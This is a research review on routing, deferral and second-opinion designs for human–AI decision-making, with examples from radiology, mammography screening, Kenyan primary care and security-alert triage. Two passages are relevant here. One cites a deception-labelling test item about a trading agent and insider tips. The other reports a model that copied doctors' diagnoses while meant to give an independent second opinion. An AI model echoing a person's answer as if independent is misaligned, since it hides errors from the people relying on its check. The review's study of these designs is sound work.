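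As in the earlier study, the clearest gain was on questions that people could research on the web. Routing raised Sonnet's accuracy on these by 4.6 points, from 81.2%. With Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 89.2% on the same questions without routing, the gain was 0.4 points and could be due to chance.

Some of the most useful human answers were never used because the model was consistently wrong. In one task, people and Sonnet judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. People were much better at spotting the danger. Among instructions that spelled out the objects and actions, they correctly refused 48 that Sonnet would have carried out, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people would have carried out. People also refused more safe instructions. But in 39 cases where people would have corrected Sonnet on an unsafe task, Sonnet had given the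 same wrong answer all five times, so the consistency rule kept that answer.

Even when the right case reaches a person, the model's help can undo the benefit. In one example, a trading agent disclosed insider tips in a report to its manager, so the correct label was "not deceptive". Sonnet got this wrong, but its confidence was low enough for a threshold rule to pass the case to a person. All three unaided workers answered correctly. Three others saw Sonnet's candidate answers, with a short argument for each, and all three answered incorrectly, although they were less confident than the unaided workers. The example was hand-picked, but it fits the fact-checking results. People's independent judgement is most useful on uncertain cases, but the model's arguments are also most likely to mislead them on those cases.

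### Letting the system choose when to show advice

Since a model's advice helps people on some cases and hurts on others, a system could learn when to show it. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested such a system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. For each condition on a chest X-ray, the system either accepts the AI's answer, asks a radiologist who hasn't seen that answer, or asks a radiologist who has.

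The main test used 324 X-rays and the radiologists' recorded answers from the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues described earlier. Different radiologists had read different images, so the researchers pooled their answers, with and without AI advice, as if they came from a single expert. The AI covered 14 conditions.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists without advice | 91.9% |
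| Radiologists with advice | 92.3% |
| Ordinary deferral (AI or unadvised radiologist) | 92.0% |
| Deferral with optional advice | 97.5% |

The system with optional advice sent 38.2% of the decisions to radiologists. Ordinary deferral, the design that most of the theory covers, did not raise accuracy on these X-rays. If these results hold up, most of the benefit comes from controlling what the person sees.

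There are good reasons to doubt the 97.5%, however. A rule that used only the condition in question, and nothing from the X-ray itself, scored just as well. Such a rule makes the same choice for every patient on a given condition, so it could gain five points only if the best option varied greatly between conditions. Sun and colleagues do report that the AI clearly outperformed unadvised radiologists on some conditions, such as fractures. But ordinary deferral should then have gained at least a little by giving those conditions to the AI. They suspect that ordinary deferral learned accidental patterns in a small dataset, which would make its result a failure of training more than evidence against deferral.

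The result also conflicts with the finding by Agarwal and colleagues that showing a radiologist the AI's answer was rarely the best choice, because here the improvement depended on having that option. The two analyses define the right answer and measure success differently, so both could be correct, but a result this large needs confirming with new patients and individual radiologists.

Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays and again found that optional advice beat ordinary deferral. But those datasets had no readings by radiologists with AI advice, so the researchers simulated both those readings and the AI's answers. They varied each simulated reader's accuracy by condition, which built in the kind of pattern a deferral rule can learn. They also report only accuracy, and because most conditions are absent from most X-rays, a system can score high while missing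 many of the diseases present.

### What carries over to security analysts

The table compares the results without AI help for the people. In each study, the people's answer combined several people's judgements.

| | Model alone | People alone | With routing | Whose answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | Majority of about five online workers |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | Majority of three online workers |
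| Shi and colleagues, with Sonnet | 67.0% | 64.6% | 67.9% | Majority of three online workers |
| Sun and colleagues | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.0% | Pooled radiologists |

The gap in overall accuracy between people and the model doesn't predict how much it helps to pass cases to people. Radiologists were almost exactly as accurate as the AI, yet ordinary deferral gained nothing. DeepMind's raters were seven points less accurate than the model, and routing cases to them still helped, most of all on facts they could look up. The closest equivalent in a SOC is an alert that an analyst can settle by checking something the model can't, such as by phoning the laptop's owner.

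The model in the university SOC was uncertain about the tunnel alerts, and analysts had useful knowledge about them. Routing worked at DeepMind because the model there was also uncertain about cases where people had useful knowledge. But nobody measured how often the SOC analysts were right, so the result is promising but doesn't show that routing raised accuracy.

Experienced analysts should do better on the cases passed to them than online workers would, and DeepMind's third round suggests that skill can matter more than help from the model. In that round, showing practised raters the model's full output lowered their accuracy. A sensible starting point for uncertain alerts is therefore to show analysts the log records the model found but not its verdict. This advice is based on fact-checking by non-specialists, so a SOC should test it on its own analysts.

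A SOC that sends each alert to one analyst also can't expect the benefit of a majority vote. In DeepMind's second round, single raters without help were right on 67.3% of the low-confidence sentences. Sending each of those sentences to one such rater would have raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, compared with 1.6 points for the majority vote in the first round.

Calibration needs checking separately for each kind of alert. Shi and colleagues adjusted their models' confidence until it matched accuracy fairly well across all tasks combined, but within single tasks it was still off by 14 to 18 percentage points on average. In a SOC, a model could be overconfident about stolen passwords and underconfident about malware and still look well calibrated overall. A single confidence threshold would then pass too few password alerts and too many malware alerts to people.

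None of these studies used the strongest models now available. A better model will probably be uncertain less often, so people will have less to add. If it were uncertain about only 3% of alerts and analysts had the same 11-point advantage as DeepMind's raters, passing those alerts to them would raise overall accuracy by about a third of a percentage point. In a queue of 10,000 alerts, that is more than 30 additional correct answers. Whether they justify the analysts' work depends on how many are attacks that the model would have closed, which these accuracy figures don't measure.

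A SOC can find out whether routing would help with a fairly small test. Analysts could judge a few hundred of the model's least confident alerts without seeing its verdicts, and the team could then establish the correct answer wherever analysts and model disagree. In DeepMind's test, 280 sentences were enough to show that an 11-point advantage was unlikely to be chance. The team should count threats and harmless alerts separately. It should also include some alerts the model was confident about, since more than half of the errors in DeepMind's test remained among such cases.

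## Do structured second opinions do better than a person checking the model's answer?

Second-opinion protocols ask both the model and a person about each case, whereas routing asks only one of them. In trials, they have made people more accurate than they were alone, but few results show the pair outperforming a stronger model. The results depend heavily on who settles disagreements. All the trials below come from medicine, so they show how the designs behave but can't tell us how well they would work on security alerts.

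### Designing a protocol

A team first has to decide whether analysts judge an alert before or after seeing the model's verdict. Analysts who have already seen the verdict may look only for evidence that fits it. If they judge the alert before seeing the verdict, they have their own answer to compare with the model's, but they have to investigate from scratch.

The team also has to decide whether either party sees the other's answer. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* explains that in breast screening programmes with two readers, the second reader may or may not know what the first decided. A model can copy a person's answer too, so it may also need to answer without seeing the person's.

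When the person and the model disagree, the same person can reconsider, a second person can decide, or a panel can discuss the case. The person can see the model's opinion on every case, or only when it conflicts with what they are about to do.

The main reason to have people record an answer before they see the model's is that they may otherwise rely on the model too much. In Microsoft's phishing trial, over-reliance led analysts to overlook planted attacks that the agent had cleared. People can still abandon their first answer, but the disagreement is then on record and can trigger a rule. The recorded answers also provide the unaided human judgements needed to train a deferral rule.

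### Seventy doctors and a model that compares notes

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps.

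The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions. In one group, 27 doctors saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using ordinary sources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the model. For either group, the model could then produce a synthesis that listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The doctor made the final decision. Graders who didn't know where an answer came from scored it on a 19-point scale.

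| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary sources | 75% |
| Doctors, with the model as second opinion | 82% |
| Doctors, with the model as first opinion | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The abstract gives 90% for the model alone, which is close to its median score of 89.5%. Both protocols clearly did better than ordinary sources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and so could the gap between the doctors and the model.

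Going by average scores, the doctors who saw the model's opinion first closed about four fifths of the 12-point gap between unaided doctors and the model, and the other group closed a little over half of it. Neither group scored higher than the model, so the trial doesn't show complementarity. It also doesn't prove that either group equalled the model. The researchers planned the trial to detect a ten-point difference between the two orders and scored only 30 of the model's own answers, so they could easily have missed a loss of several points. An organisation that cared only about the score on these cases would have done at least as well with the model alone, and saved more than ten minutes of a doctor's time per case.

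It is also uncertain whether the structure itself helped. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, doctors with an ordinary chatbot did not score significantly better than doctors without one, even though the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit their collaborative design for the later improvement. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one, and neither trial randomly assigned some doctors to a structured chatbot and others to an ordinary one. The 75% baseline comes from the first answers of the doctors who later got the model's second opinion, so part of their gain may come from looking at each case twice.

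Doctors took longer when they answered before the model, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when they answered after it, but this difference could be due to chance. Without the six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

### When the model copies the person

The model was supposed to give an independent second opinion to doctors who answered first. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but its prompt already contained them. In a sample of 29 cases, the model's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the model had not seen any answers, its list included all three of the doctors' diagnoses for the same cases only 3% of the time.

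This defeats much of the purpose of a second opinion. If the model repeats an analyst's mistake, the analyst will take the agreement as confirmation, and a rule that acts on disagreements won't be triggered. The same effect may explain why the doctors who went first scored about nine points lower than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps.

The model should work in a separate session that never receives the person's answer, because telling it to ignore that answer is not enough. This is simple to set up in software, and a later step can compare the two answers.

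### The price of committing first

People who commit to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several protocols in four studies of medical diagnosis. The AI's accuracy was between 70% and 84%, and in at least two of the studies the researchers simulated its answers.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart tracings (ECG) | Spine X-rays | Endoscopy videos |
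|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Person sees the AI's answer first | 84% | 82% | not tested | not tested |
| Person answers, sees the AI's answer, may revise | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second person settles disagreements (simulated) | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The fourth row, where people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, is the usual safeguard against over-reliance. It beat the AI alone only on spine X-rays. On knee scans, radiologists who had already committed to an answer improved by one point after seeing the answer of an AI that was more accurate than they were. When they saw the AI's answer from the start, they did seven points better and beat the AI. So the safeguard replaced over-reliance with under-reliance, which is the worse mistake when the model is stronger.

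The ECG result is in the same direction, but different people used each protocol, so part of the 16-point difference may reflect their skill. Simulated errors may also be easier to spot than a real model's, which would make the result in the third row look better than it should.

Independent judgements can still be useful, but these results suggest that the person who made the first judgement is often the wrong one to settle the disagreement. That fits the earlier chest X-ray experiment, where a formula combined radiologists' unaided opinions with the AI's better than the radiologists did themselves.

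### Two people to overrule the model

The design in the last row of the table is the least interactive. One person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides the case. Cabitza and colleagues call this displacement. They simulated it by drawing random pairs of people from the recorded answers and working out what the rule would have decided.

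With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote in which it takes two people to overrule the AI. The earlier break-even rule for review therefore applies, with c and h again the shares of the model's wrong and right answers that people overturn. If each person is right with probability H and all errors are independent,

c = H²

h = (1 − H)²

For people who are right 80% of the time, c is 64% and h is 4%. A pair of such people improves any model that is right less than 94% of the time. A single person of the same skill who replaced the model's answer at every disagreement would improve only a model that was right less than 80% of the time.

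The same arithmetic explains the failure on heart tracings. People were right about these 54% of the time, so a pair of them could improve a model only if its accuracy was below 58%. The AI's accuracy was 70%. On knee scans, the formula predicts an accuracy of 86.9%, and the simulation gave 87%. On endoscopy videos, the formula predicts about 88%, but the simulation gave 85%, perhaps because people and the AI tended to make the same mistakes.

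Some of the benefit comes from having more people rather than from the AI. On the knee scans, a vote among three independent radiologists would be right about 85% of the time. The published margins of error for the fifth row are also too narrow, because they depend on how many random draws the researchers made, not on how many doctors took part.

Displacement takes less human effort than it seems to. The AI and the first radiologist agreed on 68% of the knee scans, so each scan needed an average of 1.32 human judgements, compared with two in the protocol where people answer and then reconsider.

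Applied to the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, with independent errors, the rule gives these results:

| | Threats caught (of 100) | False alarms | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 210 | 0 |
| All alerts, second analyst settles disagreements | 93 | 81 | 10,925 |
| Flagged alerts only, one analyst can dismiss | 72 | 15 | 300 |
| Flagged alerts only, two analysts must agree to dismiss | 86 | 29 | 513 |

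The method in the second row does better than the model on both counts, but an analyst has to judge every alert. The method in the last row is more practical because the model closes the alerts it classifies as harmless. Two analysts must agree to dismiss an alert that the model flagged. Compared with letting one analyst dismiss these alerts, this catches 14 more attacks but adds 14 false alarms and 213 second reviews, which take about 35 hours at ten minutes each.

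A second analyst helps less if both analysts tend to make the same mistakes. If the second analyst repeated half of the first one's wrong dismissals instead of a fifth, the team would catch 81 threats. The total in the last row also can't exceed the 90 threats the model catches on its own.

### An extra reader for mammograms

Breast screening offers real tests of using a panel to settle disagreements. In MASAI, the AI's score determined how many radiologists read each image. Other studies treat the AI as a separate reader.

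*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI flagged the mammogram as suspicious, it went to a conference of two readers and a programme director, who could see the AI's result and decided whether to call the woman back.

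| Who could refer cases to the conference | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women called back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 13 that the AI missed. Four of those 13 were triple-negative, an aggressive type, while all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were in a less aggressive group. Adding the AI to two radiologists led to about 86 more conference cases and 15 more women called back for each additional cancer found. The study counts only cancers that at least one reader found, so it can't show how many all three missed.

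Replacing one radiologist with the AI would have kept about half the gain. Lehnen and colleagues calculate that one average radiologist and the AI would have found about 110 cancers, five more than two radiologists, with roughly the same number of women called back. This comparison is more relevant to a security team, because few teams can put two analysts on every alert.

### What panels do with the model's objections

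A panel can discard the cases the team wanted a second opinion on. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, examined this in a Swedish trial of 54,991 women, in which two radiologists and an AI read each mammogram independently.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Called back | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
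| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| One radiologist and AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |

When only the AI had flagged the image, the panel called back a third as many women as when only one radiologist had, yet found twice as many cancers among them. When one radiologist and the AI agreed, the panel found nearly seven times as many cancers as when two radiologists agreed, but called back fewer women. The panel may have been good at picking out the AI's best flags, but the figures don't show how many cancers it dismissed, because the women it sent home had no further tests as part of this process.

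A British study with longer follow-up answers part of that question. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women and replaced the second reader's original opinion with Google's AI output. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then settled the disputed cases, and at one of the two centres also reviewed cases that both readers had flagged.

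Over roughly the next three years, 371 of the women were diagnosed with a cancer that the original screening hadn't detected. The first reader or the AI had flagged about 124 of these cases, compared with about 51 for the two original readers. About 31 of the 124 were still flagged after the pairs made their decisions, compared with 21 in the all-human process, so this last step removed most of the AI's advantage in early detection.

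The pairs had reasons to be strict. They correctly dismissed 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, and real cancers were rare among the cases they saw. They overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. The cancer's location was recorded for 84 of these women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so a reader who checked the marked spot would have found nothing. Many of the women also had earlier mammograms, which only the readers could use for comparison.

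Overall accuracy was about the same as with two human readers, and total reading time fell by an estimated 40%. The number of first readings fell by half, but the number of cases needing settlement rose by 53%, which reduced the time saved.

One possible response is to hide which opinion came from the AI, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first opinions from either an AI or a colleague. When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, the radiologists had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the opinion came from the AI. Telling them the source raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6% to 19.1%.

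But this AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, so extra suspicion of it was justified. In the Swedish trial, the AI's flags led to more cancers being found than a radiologist's flags did, so suspicion was probably harmful. A label helps when people's trust in the source matches its track record. If a SOC's model is stronger than its analysts but they distrust it, the team has a good reason to leave the label off.

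### A model that intervenes only when it objects

People can also decide first, with the model's opinion used only when it differs from theirs. In the GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI's opinion was used only if human readers had decided not to call a woman back and the AI disagreed. Two or three senior readers then looked at the case again, with the suspicious areas marked. This leaves the normal process unchanged and adds work only on disputed cases.

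Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a similar safety net in ordinary consultations. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training. An earlier version of the tool gave feedback on request, but clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

The current version, built on GPT-4o, checks the record whenever the clinician finishes an important field, but the clinician still makes every decision. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, which the clinician can ignore, and a red alert for serious ones, which the clinician has to acknowledge.

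*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. Independent doctors rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, or about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits.

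Getting clinicians to act on the alerts took work. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where clinicians couldn't see the alerts. After Penda made the tool faster, had respected clinicians coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, the share fell to 20%. In the first month, before most of this effort, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance.

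Timing mattered too. When the tool's feedback came only once the patient was on the way to the pharmacy or laboratory, clinicians had often already explained the plan and were reluctant to take it back. A SOC would face the same problem if the model flagged a problem after an analyst had told a customer that everything was fine.

The doctors still found treatment errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green. They often disagreed about what counted as an error, so that figure is rough. They also judged the written notes, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can improve ratings more than it improves care. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, and its employees helped write the paper.

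In a larger test of what happened to patients, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, later enrolled about 9,700 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Expert reviewers again preferred the records and plans of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of reviewers agreeing that a treatment plan was appropriate were about 70% higher for those clinicians.

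Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

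Two things may explain why better plans didn't lead to clearly better outcomes. Failures were rare in both groups, which left little room for improvement and made small effects hard to detect. Clinicians also often didn't fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts considered the clinician's decision on whether to follow the advice unjustified.

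Neither Penda study measured how the model would have done alone on the same patients. They show that a safety net can improve people's work, but not that people with a safety net do better than the model alone.

A SOC's objections would probably be right less often than Penda's, because attacks are so rare. Suppose analysts judged all 10,000 alerts in the queue and the model objected whenever they cleared one it considered a threat. If the analysts' and the model's errors were independent, the model would raise 213 objections and flag 18 of the 20 attacks the analysts missed. That would make the objections valuable, but 11 out of 12 would be wrong, and analysts might soon learn to click past them. Penda had the same worry and made its threshold for red alerts stricter when they appeared too often. A SOC could do the same, but the model would then miss some of the 18 attacks.

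### One disputed alert

Cabitza and colleagues say their framework still needs testing outside medicine. The case of the laptop that opened a tunnel to an outside machine at two in the morning can illustrate how a protocol could work in a SOC. The details below are a suggestion based on the medical results, and no trial has tested this exact combination.

Suppose the team wants two opinions on every alert of this kind. The model investigates in its own session and concludes with 97% confidence that the activity is harmless, because students on this network often set up such tunnels. An analyst, who sees the alert and the logs but not the model's conclusion, judges the activity suspicious because the laptop is sending out far more data than usual. Both record a verdict, a confidence level and their evidence before anyone sees either answer.

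The disagreement is evidence about whether an alert is an attack. The analyst in the earlier queue flags 80% of threats and about 7% of harmless alerts, so a threat is 11 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless alert. If the two judgements are independent, the analyst's flag raises the chance of an attack from 3% to about 25%. The true figure is probably lower, because both judgements are based on the same logs.

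Under Cabitza and colleagues' rule, a second analyst now judges the alert blind. If this analyst also flags it, the chance of an attack rises to about 79%. If not, the chance falls to about 7%, and the majority vote closes the alert. That is a mistake for a team that considers a missed attack as bad as 100 false alarms, because the expected harm of closing the alert equals that of about seven false alarms. A simple majority suits jobs where both kinds of error are about equally bad, but here one credible objection should be enough to keep the alert open.

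More votes on the same logs also add less than a new fact would. The two records show that the dispute is about whether the laptop's owner set up the tunnel. A senior analyst can phone the owner and take the laptop off the network until somebody answers. If the alert turns out to be harmless, a student has lost a connection for a few hours.

In a dispute, the senior analyst should see the evidence from both sides without being told which side is the model's. The evidence should point to something specific, such as the log line that shows the unusual transfer. The British readers often dismissed the AI when it had marked the wrong place, and an analyst will do the same if the cited record doesn't support the conclusion.

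Once the owner has answered, the team records whether the analyst or the model was right. After a few hundred disputes, it will know which kinds of alert the analyst is usually right about and which the analyst is almost never right about, and it can stop asking for second opinions on the latter.

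## Do the designs hold up when attackers adapt and analysts change?

A SOC that stops asking its analysts for second opinions on the kinds of alert they seldom get right is assuming that future alerts will resemble past ones. Medical screening programmes can usually assume this because tumours don't adapt to new detection software, but intruders do adapt, and they choose which kinds of attack to attempt. Analysts also change, both during a shift and over years of working with a model.

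### When the mix of attacks changes

A model's recall is an average over many kinds of attack, so attackers can lower it by using some kinds more often, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model catches 97% of common attacks and 27% of rare ones, and nine attacks in ten are common. Its overall recall is 90%. If attackers notice what gets through and use the rare kinds half the time, recall falls to 62%.

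Error limits based on past alerts fail for the same reason. In the queue of 10,000 alerts, a conformal limit of 1% lets the system close about one of the 100 threats. In tests by Kisielewicz and colleagues, one model closed 65% of a family of web attacks missing from its training data. If 20 of the 100 threats were of a new kind and the model closed the same share of them, the system would close about 14 threats in total, and analysts would notice only a slightly shorter queue.

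A model can perform poorly for a long time before anyone notices. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, hundreds of US hospitals used a commercial model for predicting sepsis before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, so nobody could judge the model's overall record. The sepsis model may never have been good, but a SOC would have the same difficulty noticing that a good model had become worse.

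Confident errors do the most harm in designs where the model can close an alert by itself, which include AI-first triage with closing, confidence routing and most learned deferral. Routing gives some protection if unfamiliar cases make the model unsure. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) progressively removed examples of one class from a model's training data on galaxy images. With two of the three deferral methods they tried, that class's share of the cases passed to people rose from about half to about 90%. But a model can be confidently wrong about kinds of cases it has never seen, as the web attacks show. A second opinion on every alert is the design least exposed to confident errors, because a person looks at the alert however sure the model is.

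Random audits can reveal a new kind of attack, though they seldom catch a particular intruder. Suppose a team audits 5% of closed alerts and its auditors recognise 80% of the threats they see. Each wrongly closed attack then has a 4% chance of discovery, so an intruder who breaks in only once will usually escape the audit. If the model wrongly closes 13 attacks of the new kind in every 10,000 alerts, the team has a 41% chance of finding at least one in the first 10,000 alerts and an 80% chance by 30,000. An enterprise with 3,000 alerts a day would reach 30,000 in about ten days. The audits take roughly 80 hours per 10,000 alerts.

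Retesting can find some weaknesses sooner. A team can rerun its simulated attacks and add new ones whenever the model, the network or the known threats change. If the model misses any attacks, the team can tighten the closing threshold.

An attacker might also influence which alerts reach a person, by making a dangerous alert look routine or many harmless ones look doubtful. Montreuil and colleagues (2025), cited by Pesenti and colleagues, offer training algorithms and mathematical guarantees for two-stage deferral under adversarial conditions. Such guarantees usually cover small changes to an input, but an intruder can also behave in an entirely different way, so a SOC with such a system would still need audits.

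### When too many alerts need a person

Confidence routing is most exposed to a surge, because something unfamiliar on the network can lower the model's confidence on many alerts at once. AI-first triage has a similar problem if the model flags far more alerts than usual. A second-opinion protocol that covers every alert needs so many people that any increase in alerts can overwhelm it.

Take the earlier rule that passes on 3% of alerts, which sends analysts 12 an hour on a normal day and 60 an hour when traffic is five times as heavy. At ten minutes per alert, two analysts can just keep up with the normal load. If the surge lasts four hours, it leaves them with a backlog of 192 alerts that they can never clear, because new alerts take all their time. In general,

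time to clear the backlog = length of surge × (surge rate − capacity) / (capacity − normal rate)

Three analysts would need 28 hours after the surge to catch up, and four would need 12. Spare capacity therefore matters much more than you would expect from the average workload. The extra analysts can do the audits on quiet days and postpone them during a surge.

A team also has to decide in advance what happens to alerts nobody has reached. If they close automatically after a few hours, anyone who can cause a surge of alerts can get some closed unread. Keeping them open and putting the potentially most harmful ones first is safer, but the ranking comes from the same model that was unsure about them. A bad ranking is probably why CSIRO's simulated analyst ran out of time with many critical alerts still waiting.

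### Deferral rules for people who tire

Most deferral rules treat a person as equally accurate all day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on the average of those figures would send radiologists too few cases early in the morning and too many late in the morning.

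Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, published a system in April that takes tiredness into account. It is called FALCON, and it decides who gets a case by looking at the case itself and at n, the number of cases the person has already handled in that session. The simulated person first warms up and then tires:

accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n/n₁)², up to the peak at n₁ cases

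accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n₂))), after the peak

Here n₂ is the midpoint of the decline and k sets how steep it is. One of the paper's example curves, for a session of 200 cases, starts at 90%, rises to almost 100% after the person has handled ten cases, then falls to 85% after 75 cases and 72% after 100.

FALCON is trained by reinforcement learning and receives a point for every correct final answer. Each case it gives to the person makes that person slightly less accurate on later cases, so it learns to save the person for cases where the AI is weak. The team also sets a lower and an upper limit on the person's share of the work, and during training a penalty grows whenever the share is outside those limits.

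Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four image collections. Averaged over every division of work from all-human to all-AI, FALCON was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. When they trained the methods on one pattern of fatigue at a time, the advantage was 0.8 points for people who hardly tired, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for rapid fatigue.

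These results come from simulated people, and they show that the method works if real people tire as the formula assumes. The test described as using real human data took a published curve, in which radiologists' recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to simulated answers about images of colon tissue. When fresh, the simulated people were usually stronger than the AI, unlike analysts in a SOC with a stronger model. The formula also treats every case as equally tiring, although the cases a deferral system passes to people tend to be hard.

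Mou and colleagues, in a November paper, don't assume a fixed curve. One version of their system trains a separate deferral rule for each position in a session. The other uses a recurrent network, a model with a memory of earlier steps, whose inputs include whether the person's last checked answer was right. This feedback exists only for cases the system passed to the person, since the person never answers the others.

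The main test used simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three real people. Those three had labelled everyday photographs for an earlier dataset, and their accuracy had changed during the session.

| | Ordinary deferral | Recurrent network | Gain when replaying real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| Annotator 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
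| Annotator 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The last column uses the 200 answers each person actually gave, in their original order, which is better evidence than answers generated by a formula. The smallest gain could still be due to chance. The system also did better than ordinary deferral on chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. For the X-rays, the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to tell apart.

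Most of the gain came from knowing when in a session people usually get worse. Withholding all information about whether the person's answers were right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. That information mattered more when a simulated person had an unexpected bad spell, but it added only 0.58 points in the case reported for a 15-point drop in accuracy. A SOC seldom learns quickly whether an analyst was right, but a simple record of how accuracy changes over a shift might provide much of the benefit.

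A system that rarely passes cases to an expert can't detect when that expert's accuracy has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest passing on an occasional case to check, and a SOC could use planted cases for this. They also warn that employers could use records of each expert's accuracy to monitor workers, and recommend using the records only for deferral decisions.

Fatigue-aware rules leave more alerts to the model on heavy days, when analysts are tired. This raises accuracy in the simulations because case difficulty doesn't depend on workload. In a SOC, however, a heavy day may also be the day of an attack the model has never seen, and the rules would then rely more on the model when it is unreliable. Bringing in a rested analyst would avoid the choice between a tired person and an unreliable model.

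### How sorting changes the analyst's job

When a model sorts a mixed stream of alerts, it creates two queues with unusual shares of threats. Learned deferral gives people the hard cases, which often contain a much higher share of threats than the original stream. Pesenti and colleagues tested three deferral methods on a set of chest X-rays in which about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Each method sent 10% of images to people, including 38–48% of those showing a collapsed lung. If collapsed lungs were as common in the test set as in training, they would make up roughly 12–16% of the human queue. An audit pile of closed alerts has a much lower share of threats, perhaps one in 2,000.

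A queue of only hard cases probably tires people faster, but there is little direct evidence for this. People who classified 150 galaxy images from a deferral system showed no decline in accuracy over the session. Pesenti and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied working on deferred cases than on randomly chosen ones. Neither result is strong evidence about how people would fare over an eight-hour shift of difficult investigations.

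The evidence is better for the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. This effect makes audits of closed alerts difficult. Pesenti and colleagues summarise experiments that found it even among newly trained airport screeners, when targets appeared in no more than about 10% of images. Observers also decided faster that no target was present. Researchers attribute the effect to a shift in how much evidence people require before they report a target.

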